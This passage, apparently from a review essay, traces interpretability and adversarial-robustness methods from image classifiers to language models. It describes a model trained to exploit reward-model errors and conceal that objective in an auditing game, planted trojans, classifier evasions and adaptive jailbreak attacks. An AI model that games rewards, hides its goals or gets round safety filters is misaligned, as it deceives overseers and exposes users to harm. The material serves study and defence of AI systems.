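where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary one-layer model has no bump. The altered one-layer model had one, and the altered two-layer model went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They called the evidence strong and causal for small models without MLP layers. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, and they didn't run a complete set of tests with heads switched off. They suggested that other pairs of cooperating heads may form during the same bump in the training loss, and that in a big model these might account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

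Later tests of induction heads gave mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the output of all induction heads was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted patterns in made-up tokens no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2025 that when larger models learn a task from a few examples, a different kind of head, which represents the task itself, matters more. Induction heads are real and useful, but the claim that they account for most learning from context now looks too strong.

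"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random text, because reading the weights becomes much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. A head counts if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score. The case for curve detectors, by contrast, had rested partly on their weights.

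Researchers still read weights directly in small models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices of an induction head and worked out how training produces it. Using a simplified task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the length of the text.

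### Why the old tools failed

Feature visualization did not transfer to language models because text is discrete. An optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it cannot make "cat" slightly more like "dog". Moving the list of numbers that represents a token a small step along the gradient usually produces a list that matches no token. Trying every combination of real tokens is infeasible, since even a ten-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ possibilities.

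For language models, researchers used real text instead of synthetic inputs and looked for the passages that activate a neuron most. Giving up synthetic inputs may have mattered less than it seemed, since Borowski and colleagues had found that people predicted how InceptionV1 channels would respond better from photographs than from synthetic images. In a 2023 talk, Olah compared the synthetic images to variable names in a computer program. They hint at what a neuron responds to, but the evidence comes from the weights and from detailed tests. Passages of text can label neurons in the same way.

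Losing the single neuron as a unit of interpretation was more serious. Elhage and colleagues had found that neurons in MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, were much harder to interpret than those in InceptionV1. The exception was a group about 5% of the way through the network, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Individual numbers in the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because rotating the whole stream, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A direction in the stream may mean something, but there is no reason to expect any single number to.

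Olah thought that language models have more superposition than image classifiers for two reasons. First, language involves far more concepts worth representing, and most are rare. A single photograph may contain dozens of vertical edges, but he guessed that his own name might come up once in 100 million tokens, and some language models can still identify him. In the toy model, rarer features led to more superposition. Second, a large number of neurons have to communicate through the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

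Anthropic first tried changing the networks to make them easier to understand. According to the index of its Transformer Circuits Thread, a 2022 article on "softmax linear units" described an alternative activation function that increased the share of neurons people could understand. As with adversarially trained image classifiers, studying the altered networks revealed little about the ones people used. Olah said in his talk that superposition worried him more than the size of the models. He thought that if researchers could not separate the features, they might always have missed some rare behaviour.

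### Sparse autoencoders

The tool that replaced the single neuron was the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton later took back to InceptionV1. Its first step calculates how strongly each feature is present in a list of activations $x$,

$$f_i(x) = \max\big(0, \; e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

where training sets the detecting direction $e_i$ and the threshold $c_i$. The loss again adds the reconstruction error to a penalty with weight $\lambda$.

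A case with a single feature shows how the two parts of the loss pull against each other. If $x$ has length $a$ along the feature's direction and the autoencoder gives it strength $f$, the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of true strength 5 comes out as 4.5 and one of true strength 0.4 disappears. A larger penalty gives a shorter list of features for a person to read, but it also shrinks every feature and deletes the faint ones, so part of what the network computes goes missing.

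In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, much as one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cats and cars. The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for each neuron, and the largest had 131,072. Separate features responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences and other patterns, many of which no single neuron represented.

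Templeton, Tom Conerly and colleagues moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle of its residual stream. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. The feature resembles the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, but it is a direction in the model's activations rather than a single neuron. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

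The list of features was also incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. An auditor who relied on the list would not know which concepts were missing and could overlook important ones.

### From features back to circuits

Features alone do not explain how a model gets from its input to its answer. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic returned to that question in 2025 with *Circuit Tracing* and a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and writes to all later layers. For Haiku they used 30 million features.

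They then recorded which tokens each attention head attended to on a particular prompt, and held those attention patterns fixed. The 2021 paper had introduced this trick to make a model's output a plain weighted sum of its input tokens. With the patterns fixed, an active feature $s$ contributes to a later feature $t$ by

$$a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

which is its activation times the weight connecting the two. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplied activations by gradients to estimate the same kind of quantity. A graph with features as points and these contributions as arrows, cut down to the ones that matter most, is called an attribution graph.

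When the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues checked this by suppressing the Texas features and adding California ones, after which the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as removing the detector for right-facing dog heads, but the prediction was more specific.

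Each attribution graph describes a single prompt, whereas the curve circuit held for every image. Without a correction for its errors, the substitute network gave the same most likely next token as the real model only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also do not explain why attention heads attended where they did, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head.

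### The auditing game

Researchers also applied to language models the auditing game that Olah's team played on image classifiers. In a 2019 example from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, one researcher alters a classifier so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to find the change without looking at the pictures it mislabels.

Six years later Hubinger, who had written that account, helped to run a much larger game at Anthropic. His co-authors included Olah, Daniel Ziegler and Shan Carter, who had led the work on activation atlases. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a goal. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network trained to score answers as human judges would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such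 as rating recipes more highly when they contain chocolate, and generated articles, memos and abstracts that described these errors as real. They trained the model on those documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.

The model then exploited the other five too, without having been rewarded for it. When the researchers gave it a news article describing a new error, it tended to exploit that one as well. They concluded that the model had acquired a more general tendency to do whatever it represents reward models as favouring, because 47 separate habits would not extend to new cases in this way. Further training taught it not to reveal this tendency when asked.

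Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. After a period of open exploration, they received one example of its odd behaviour and had to name the cause and list the other behaviours that came from it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and a sample of its training data, and each found the small set of invented documents. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed.

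Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that the fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes to find the model's hidden objective. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which sparse autoencoder features became active, and found one that responded to invented documents in the model's training data. The researchers later found the incriminating documents just as well with an ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to the same sentence, which weakens the evidence that the team had extracted something the model was hiding.

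The two methods gave different results on a harder version of the question. Searching the training data for a recipe for an omelette with chocolate in it returns only recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes that recipe represent the errors of reward models, and switching them on or off changes whether the chocolate appears. This is the better evidence for interpretability because it links a specific behaviour to its cause. However, the researchers found it after the game, when they already knew what to look for.

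The game is weak evidence about which method is best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background. The team that failed lacked both the training data and the model's internals, so its failure cannot show which of the two mattered. Marks and colleagues also pointed out that a real model's faults may come from many weak influences across its training, not from a few documents that describe them explicitly. The same limitation applies to any model altered by narrow extra training, which may leave traces that an ordinary fault would not.

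Still, auditing games gave the field tasks with known answers that could show an explanation to be wrong, which the InceptionV1 work had mostly lacked. Commenting on the forum version of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Nanda thought such games were among the best ways so far to test how useful different techniques are. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public copy of the model and its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Two months later, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 56 language models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit to it when asked. The behaviours range from subtle to obvious, and the models learned them through different training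 methods, which partly answers the worry that a technique could succeed through one lucky trick.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

In his 2023 talk, Olah recalled a longtime colleague telling him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was bullshit. He suspected that many people in the room agreed. In 2025, people who had worked on interpretability themselves made more specific criticisms.

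In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders. Lewis Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The standard method, a linear probe, learns a single direction $w$ from labelled examples and scores a new request by $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the model's activations on that request. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it had not seen in training. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did worse, which suggested that the features had lost information present in the activations. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

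One reply is that this was the wrong test, because a probe needs labelled examples and so can only find what somebody already knows to look for. In 2025 Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The omelette experiment fits that view, but the auditing game as a whole fits it less well, because a simple search was as good as the features at finding the documents.

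The disagreement then widened to Olah's 2019 aim of turning a whole network into something like readable code. Nanda's team wrote in December 2025 that it was giving up ambitious reverse engineering for work it could check against concrete safety tasks. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, defended the older aim. He and his colleagues had just trained small transformers with nearly all their weights forced to zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they could draw a complete circuit of only a handful of parts.

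Gao's result revives reading weights by eye, the part of the InceptionV1 work that had carried over worst to language models. It relies on building a network that suits the method, and such networks are much less capable than ordinary ones that use the same amount of computation. Researchers don't yet know whether the explanations can be carried over to an ordinary model.

### Could it have come from somewhere else?

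Olah, Carter and others worked on both image classifiers and language models, so ideas clearly could have passed from one to the other, but it is unclear how many also had another source. Elhage and colleagues said that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and that an earlier paper by Dong and colleagues had already broken an attention network into the same paths. A forum writer called Nostalgebraist had used the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream partway through the model to see what it would predict at that point. Researchers who studied BERT, an older language model, had been matching attention heads to grammatical relations for years.

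| From the image work | What happened in language models | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Features as directions | Survived | Word vectors, where directions already stood for gender or tense |
| Weights between features as circuits | Changed into graphs for one prompt | Path analysis of attention networks |
| The single neuron as the unit | Dropped for learned features | None needed |
| Superposition | Survived and became the central problem | Compressed sensing in mathematics |
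| Sparse autoencoders | Developed mainly on text, then applied to images | Sparse coding in neuroscience |
| Optimized images | Dropped for passages of real text | None needed |
| Switching parts off to test a claim | Survived | Studies of brain injury |
| Public comments and corrections | Survived | Ordinary scientific practice |

The sparse autoencoder arguably comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe patches of natural images with as few active components as possible, and it learned edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Researchers had also applied similar methods to word vectors before anyone at Anthropic did. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, published sparse autoencoders for language models shortly before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. But they said they tried the method because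 of superposition, an idea that the circuits researchers had named.

Olsson and colleagues compared their method with neuroscience, where scientists learn about a part of the brain from how it develops and from patients in whom it is damaged. Olah has pointed out that his work is much easier than neuroscience because he can record every neuron without harming the network, knows the strength of every connection, and can give a colleague exactly the same network to study. Any artificial network offers these advantages, so they don't show that the image work was necessary.

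The strongest example of an idea that carried over from image classifiers is the goal of explaining a complete mechanism. Elhage and colleagues thought the largest difference between their work and earlier studies of attention heads was that they wanted to explain the whole mechanism from input to output, while others had described which words a head attended to. That goal came directly from the attempt to explain InceptionV1. Olah found induction heads while pursuing it. Explaining them required studying two heads in different layers together, because where each head attended didn't show what the first one was for.

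## Which robustness lessons carried over to language models?

Language models with safety training still produce harmful answers when someone optimizes the input against them, much as InceptionV1 labelled an altered image of a panda a gibbon. Many people who had attacked and defended image classifiers moved on to this problem. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, had helped break dozens of image defences and expected the new field to do worse than the old one.

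In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini presented his own field as a warning. It had produced more than nine thousand papers on small changes to images in about ten years, but the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had levelled off. He demonstrated one recent defence from a top computer security conference. It classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, and when he ran its designers' own attack, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. An attack that makes a network more accurate is probably following the gradient in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

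Image classifiers were also easier to attack than language models, because anyone who can train an image classifier by gradient descent can attack it the same way. Carlini said he could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, but didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

### No small change to measure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, explained in *Position* (2025) why the problem had become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

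They started with the limit on changes to an image. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog fools nobody, because the correct label changes too. Researchers needed a limit $\epsilon$ so that the correct answer stayed fixed, and a robust classifier $f$ had to satisfy

$$f(x + \delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the prompt was. If $M$ is the language model and $H$ is the set of harmful outputs, the corresponding requirement is

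$$M(p) \notin H \quad \text{for every prompt } p$$

Under this requirement the attacker may write anything, because there is no original prompt to measure changes against. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the weights. That would be pointless against an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to be inaccurate.

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that the rule limiting attackers to small changes in an image described no real attacker. Still, the rule gave researchers a common test for ranking defences. It also made provable defences such as randomized smoothing possible, but for language models, no distance around a prompt would cover the attacks that matter.

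Rando and colleagues wrote that the discreteness of text makes automatic search over prompts almost as inefficient as random search, and that human experts often find the best attacks. Automatic attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, outperform human ones. Inefficient search also makes defense harder, because adversarial training needs a way to generate worst-case inputs quickly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) did this for images, but developers of language models mostly train on known attacks.

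After Carlini's talk, Adam Gleave asked him whether text might be easier to defend than images, since there are far fewer possible inputs to search. An image may have a million continuous values, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words drawn from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens. Carlini agreed that this could make the problem easier, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell if someone had solved it.

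Part of the difficulty is that nobody can write down the set $H$. People or other language models have to judge whether each answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues listed several ways this goes wrong. Many automatic judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing useful. People without expert knowledge can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A judge can also miss the same harmful answers as the defence. Suppose a judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, and a defence blocks exactly the ones this judge would recognize. The measured success rate of attacks is then zero, although a fifth of the harmful answers get through.

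Measuring how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness is also harder for language models. Researchers can judge a classifier by its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but people use language models for many different tasks. Safety tests alone are not enough, because a model can pass them by refusing every request. The birds-and-bicycles contest could set a minimum accuracy on ordinary pictures, but no equally simple rule exists for a general assistant. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

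Rando and colleagues considered the reply that the field has finally taken up the real problem, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. They also considered whether the new problem is easier in one respect. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, whereas a language model only has to never produce certain outputs. Christiano had hoped for something similar when he suggested that avoiding catastrophe might take little of a network's capacity. Rando and colleagues answered that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to define what a model must never output and to check that it never does. They advised researchers who want to advance the science to pick narrow, precisely defined problems, like the small-change rule. This seems to be good advice, but it carries a risk, since researchers wrote thousands of papers on the small-change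 rule without solving it.

### Training a filter on stories about injuries

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested Christiano's ideas about worst cases directly on text. Christiano had proposed the project to Redwood Research, a safety research organization. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. The "catastrophe" to avoid is a sentence in which any character suffers a new physical injury. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters scores each proposed sentence, and the system discards any that score above a threshold and tries again.

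The team chose injuries because ordinary people can recognize them but nobody can write a rule that does. This also ruled out a fully automatic attack, since a program could not check whether its altered sentence still described an injury. People therefore played the adversary. The starting data came from fan fiction, and after each of three rounds of attack the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far:

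1. Contractors wrote snippets that they considered injurious and that the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier, 12,514 in all.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it. This gave 4,904 more.

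The highlighting used the gradient with respect to the input, which image researchers had used to show which pixels mattered.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 in an ordinary test set | 2 | 2 |
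| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The final classifier had very few misses on ordinary snippets, mainly because its threshold was so strict. It rejected anything it scored above 0.18%, including about a quarter of harmless text. This reduced quality little, because the system could always generate another sentence. Readers who compared filtered and unfiltered stories preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% means no loss. An image classifier, however, must label the input it is given unless its designers let it abstain.

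Adversarial training also left performance on ordinary text unchanged, unlike Mądry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10. But the test set could not have shown an improvement, because with only two misses among about 100,000 snippets, the expected number of misses could plausibly range from a fraction of one to about seven.

A few months later, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote that the team's first announcement had been too positive in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* on LessWrong. The team had aimed for a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced an injury, and had fallen well short. A colleague needed about 40 minutes with the tool to produce a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass.

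Ziegler also reported that the classifier had hardly learned from the hardest examples. With the threshold at 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to flag telltale signs of the contractors' rewriting. Mądry and colleagues had found a similar problem in image networks that overfitted to a one-step attack. Contractors had also tended to write borderline injuries, because the instructions rewarded low classifier scores rather than gruesome injuries, so the training data contained few of the worst cases.

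One commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could spot the exploding eyes if it reasoned through the passage sentence by sentence. A team member replied that this was unsurprising, since the attack had targeted a different model. The relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools.

The classifier failed mostly because it didn't understand what it was reading, which in Christiano's terms is a benign failure. Ziegler wanted the next task to be one that a model could fail only by being capable, for example by writing its own vivid description of an injury. He did not think the project showed that adversarial training was hopeless, because the team would now make many choices differently.

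### Attacking the activations

Ziegler's contractors had to write out every failure they found, but Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training was meant for failures that nobody can write out. Latent adversarial training tests one of Christiano's suggestions by letting the adversary change the network's internal activations.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part $f$ and a later part $g$. The training objective is

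$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i), \, y_i\big)$$

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input, giving $g(f(x_i + \delta_i))$. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations that the early layers produce, giving $g(f(x_i) + \delta_i)$. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels, even when the input is text. It may also be easier to activate the part of the network that causes a hidden failure this way than to find an input that triggers it.

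The drawback is that the adversary produces some activations that no real input could. Part of the training therefore goes toward states that won't occur, with no guarantee of covering those that will. Other researchers had already used the method on image classifiers, mainly to make them resist small pixel changes without much extra compute.

To imitate an unknown failure, Casper and colleagues planted "trojans", triggers that make a network give a particular wrong answer. They then trained the network further on clean data and checked whether the trojans survived. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, four of the eight triggers were small patches pasted onto the image and four were things that already appear in some photographs. Latent adversarial training improved a measure of the tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and robustness 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for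 a set of 18 unfamiliar attacks and for the patch triggers. For the natural triggers the difference was only 1.5%. This is discouraging because a failure set off by an ordinary object is closer to what Christiano feared than one set off by a pasted patch.

On Redwood's injury data the advantage was about 1%. In some runs, adversarial training against small pixel changes made an image network more vulnerable to other kinds of attack, and under certain settings both methods made a language model more responsive to its trojan. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a version for language models that needs examples of both harmless and harmful replies to the same prompts. This version is less ambitious than the original, because developers must already know which behaviour they want to remove.

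### Screening what goes in and what comes out

Redwood's filter was a separate network that checked another network's output, and AI companies adopted the same arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the model's reply as it appears, estimating at each token whether the complete reply will be harmful so the system can stop it partway through.

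The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, it might allow explanations of school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both, other programs translate and rephrase them, and the classifiers train on the results. This process replaces the contractors who wrote and labelled Redwood's snippets, and developers can update the list when a new danger appears.

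The team invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000. They defined a universal jailbreak as a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a domain, and gave participants ten such questions. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted a strategy that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. One report looked like a complete success, but the team traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered.

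The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Whether a company will use a defence at all depends on these two increases, which are comparable to the accuracy an image classifier loses through adversarial training.

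Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, mainly reduced the computation needed to run the system. They replaced the classifier for messages with one that reads each reply together with the question, since an answer can look harmless alone. They then put a check that needs less computation in front of it, which in the final system is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. For a model of 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system averages the two scores for those cases.

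| System | Running cost, relative to the first | Serious failures found | Attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

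The drop in compute is large and easy to verify, but the evidence that the last system is also the most robust is weaker. One failure in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the first system's rate of 0.019. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

In 1,700 hours of attacks on the last system, nobody found a strategy that got answers to all eight target questions. The paid participants did not find one for the system in the third row either, but a footnote reports that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Hours of unsuccessful attacks are therefore only a rough guide to how well a system would resist a determined specialist.

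Image researchers had also tried detectors that read a network's activations, and Tramèr and colleagues got past many of them. Rando and colleagues cited the failure of such detectors as a reason to distrust similar ones in language models. Cunningham and colleagues' probe has one advantage over the older detectors because the public can't see the weights of the model it reads. This protects the probe as long as the weights stay secret, but it also prevents outside researchers from running the kind of test that exposed the weaknesses of the image defences.

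### An attacker who knows the defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) is a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples. Its introduction says that most proposed defences are quickly shown to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. The guide advises testing a defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works, and this practice carried over to language models.

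In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences for language models. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attackers who tuned their methods to each defence and used a lot of computation had success rates above 90% against most of them. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same pattern in thirteen image defences, but the designers of the language model defences had five more years of warnings to draw on.

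Researchers have since been uneven in testing defences against attackers who know about them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of several defences used together, treats this as a basic constraint. All its figures come from such attackers, and it names the one defence that the researchers could not attack that way within their budget. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites prompts, distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, those who know it exists, and those who know its exact rule, but tests only the first group. It makes no claim about the best-informed attackers and is more candid in this than many of the old image papers, but given Nasr and colleagues' results, its figures are little evidence of how well the defence would hold up.

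Some defences make models easier to attack, even when the attacker doesn't know about them. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports an audit of six defences that act on the user's input. In 11 of 30 combinations of a model and a defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. The order of the models, from most to least vulnerable, hardly changed from one defence to the next. Vulnerability depended on how developers had trained the model, and most of the added defences made no consistent difference.

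*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging, but for a narrower goal. It offers a proof that untrusted text can never authorize an action. In its own tests, no adaptive attacker managed to authorize one, even with the most inside information, though the tests covered only 30 scenarios and used another language model as the attacker. The proof is possible because an unauthorized action can be defined exactly, as can a changed label for a photograph. Harmful output has no exact definition, and the evidence that a system won't produce it still comes from people trying and failing to elicit it.

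### Do more capable systems resist attack?

These lessons matter more if systems don't automatically become robust as they improve. FAR.AI argued in its 2023 paper *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that they don't, relying mainly on evidence from the game of Go.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and it learned by playing against itself, so its whole training was aimed at withstanding an opponent. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary against it, as Gleave and colleagues had trained a blocker to defeat one particular runner. Training the adversary took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

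KataGo remained vulnerable to the adversary even when it searched many more positions. It is already strongly superhuman at 2,048 positions per move, but at 10 million it still lost 76% of its games to the adversary. An earlier adversary was easier to stop, and a search of only 32 positions defeated it. The weakness also affected two other strong Go programs. The later adversary won about 3% of its games against them without further training, and a Go player on the team learned its strategy well enough to beat one of them often.

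FAR.AI had picked Go because it expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit. The result shows that superhuman ability is not enough for robustness, at least in a narrow system. Whether a system with broader knowledge would do better remains open, as FAR.AI acknowledged. A program that has only seen Go may lack the general understanding that lets a person notice something odd about a game.

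The essay's main concern was AI systems that help train or check other AI systems. A language model trained to score highly on a flawed reward model will tend to find the flaws, even with no human attacker, much as MIRI's agent would with its burrito classifier. FAR.AI pointed out that reward models still gave high scores to some gibberish, and that developers had to add a penalty to keep language models from exploiting this during training.

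In an essay, FAR.AI put the chance of solving robustness before transformative AI at 20%, after it at 45%, and never at 35%. It counted robustness as solved as long as nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The estimates are subjective, and the essay gives no method for deriving them. For the scenario of solving robustness after transformative AI, FAR.AI drew on the history of cryptography. Codebreakers defeated new ciphers for decades until designers produced one that still appears secure, which was adopted as a standard in 2001.

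It also asked researchers to measure how robustness changes with scale. If ordinary ability grew faster than robustness, the gap between a system's usual behaviour and its worst would widen. Several later papers have made such measurements, and they disagree:

- **Image networks.** *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a line in which the rate of successful attacks falls by about 13 percentage points each time the number of parameters grows tenfold. However, the average behind this line covers random changes, masks, corrupted photographs and drawings, and none of these seems to be an attack optimized against the particular network. The line also reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so it can't hold for long.
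- **Language models trained to classify text.** *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger size did not guarantee better robustness. It helped on some tasks and in some families of models, and on one task it made no difference. Larger models were consistently harder to attack on a test of whether chat models would give harmful answers.
- **Reward models.** *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The middle one was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better as the models grew.

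*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also found that attack success rates rose smoothly and predictably as attackers used more computation. A larger model may therefore be harder to attack with a fixed amount of computation but no safer once attackers' computation has grown too. Bartoldson and colleagues' prediction that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off is consistent with this.

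The mixed results on size agree with the view of Rando and colleagues that newer language models seem harder to attack than their predecessors, but that most of the improvement is in average behaviour. Attackers could still get harmful answers from most models, and the rare successful attack matters more as models become more capable.

FAR.AI and Carlini drew similar advice from this. FAR.AI was most excited by alignment methods that would still work if some of the AI systems involved had weaknesses that others could exploit. Carlini told his audience to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. He also gave them a reason to keep testing with adversaries even if they expected none in practice. If someone trying to make a model misbehave can't do it, the model is unlikely to misbehave by chance.
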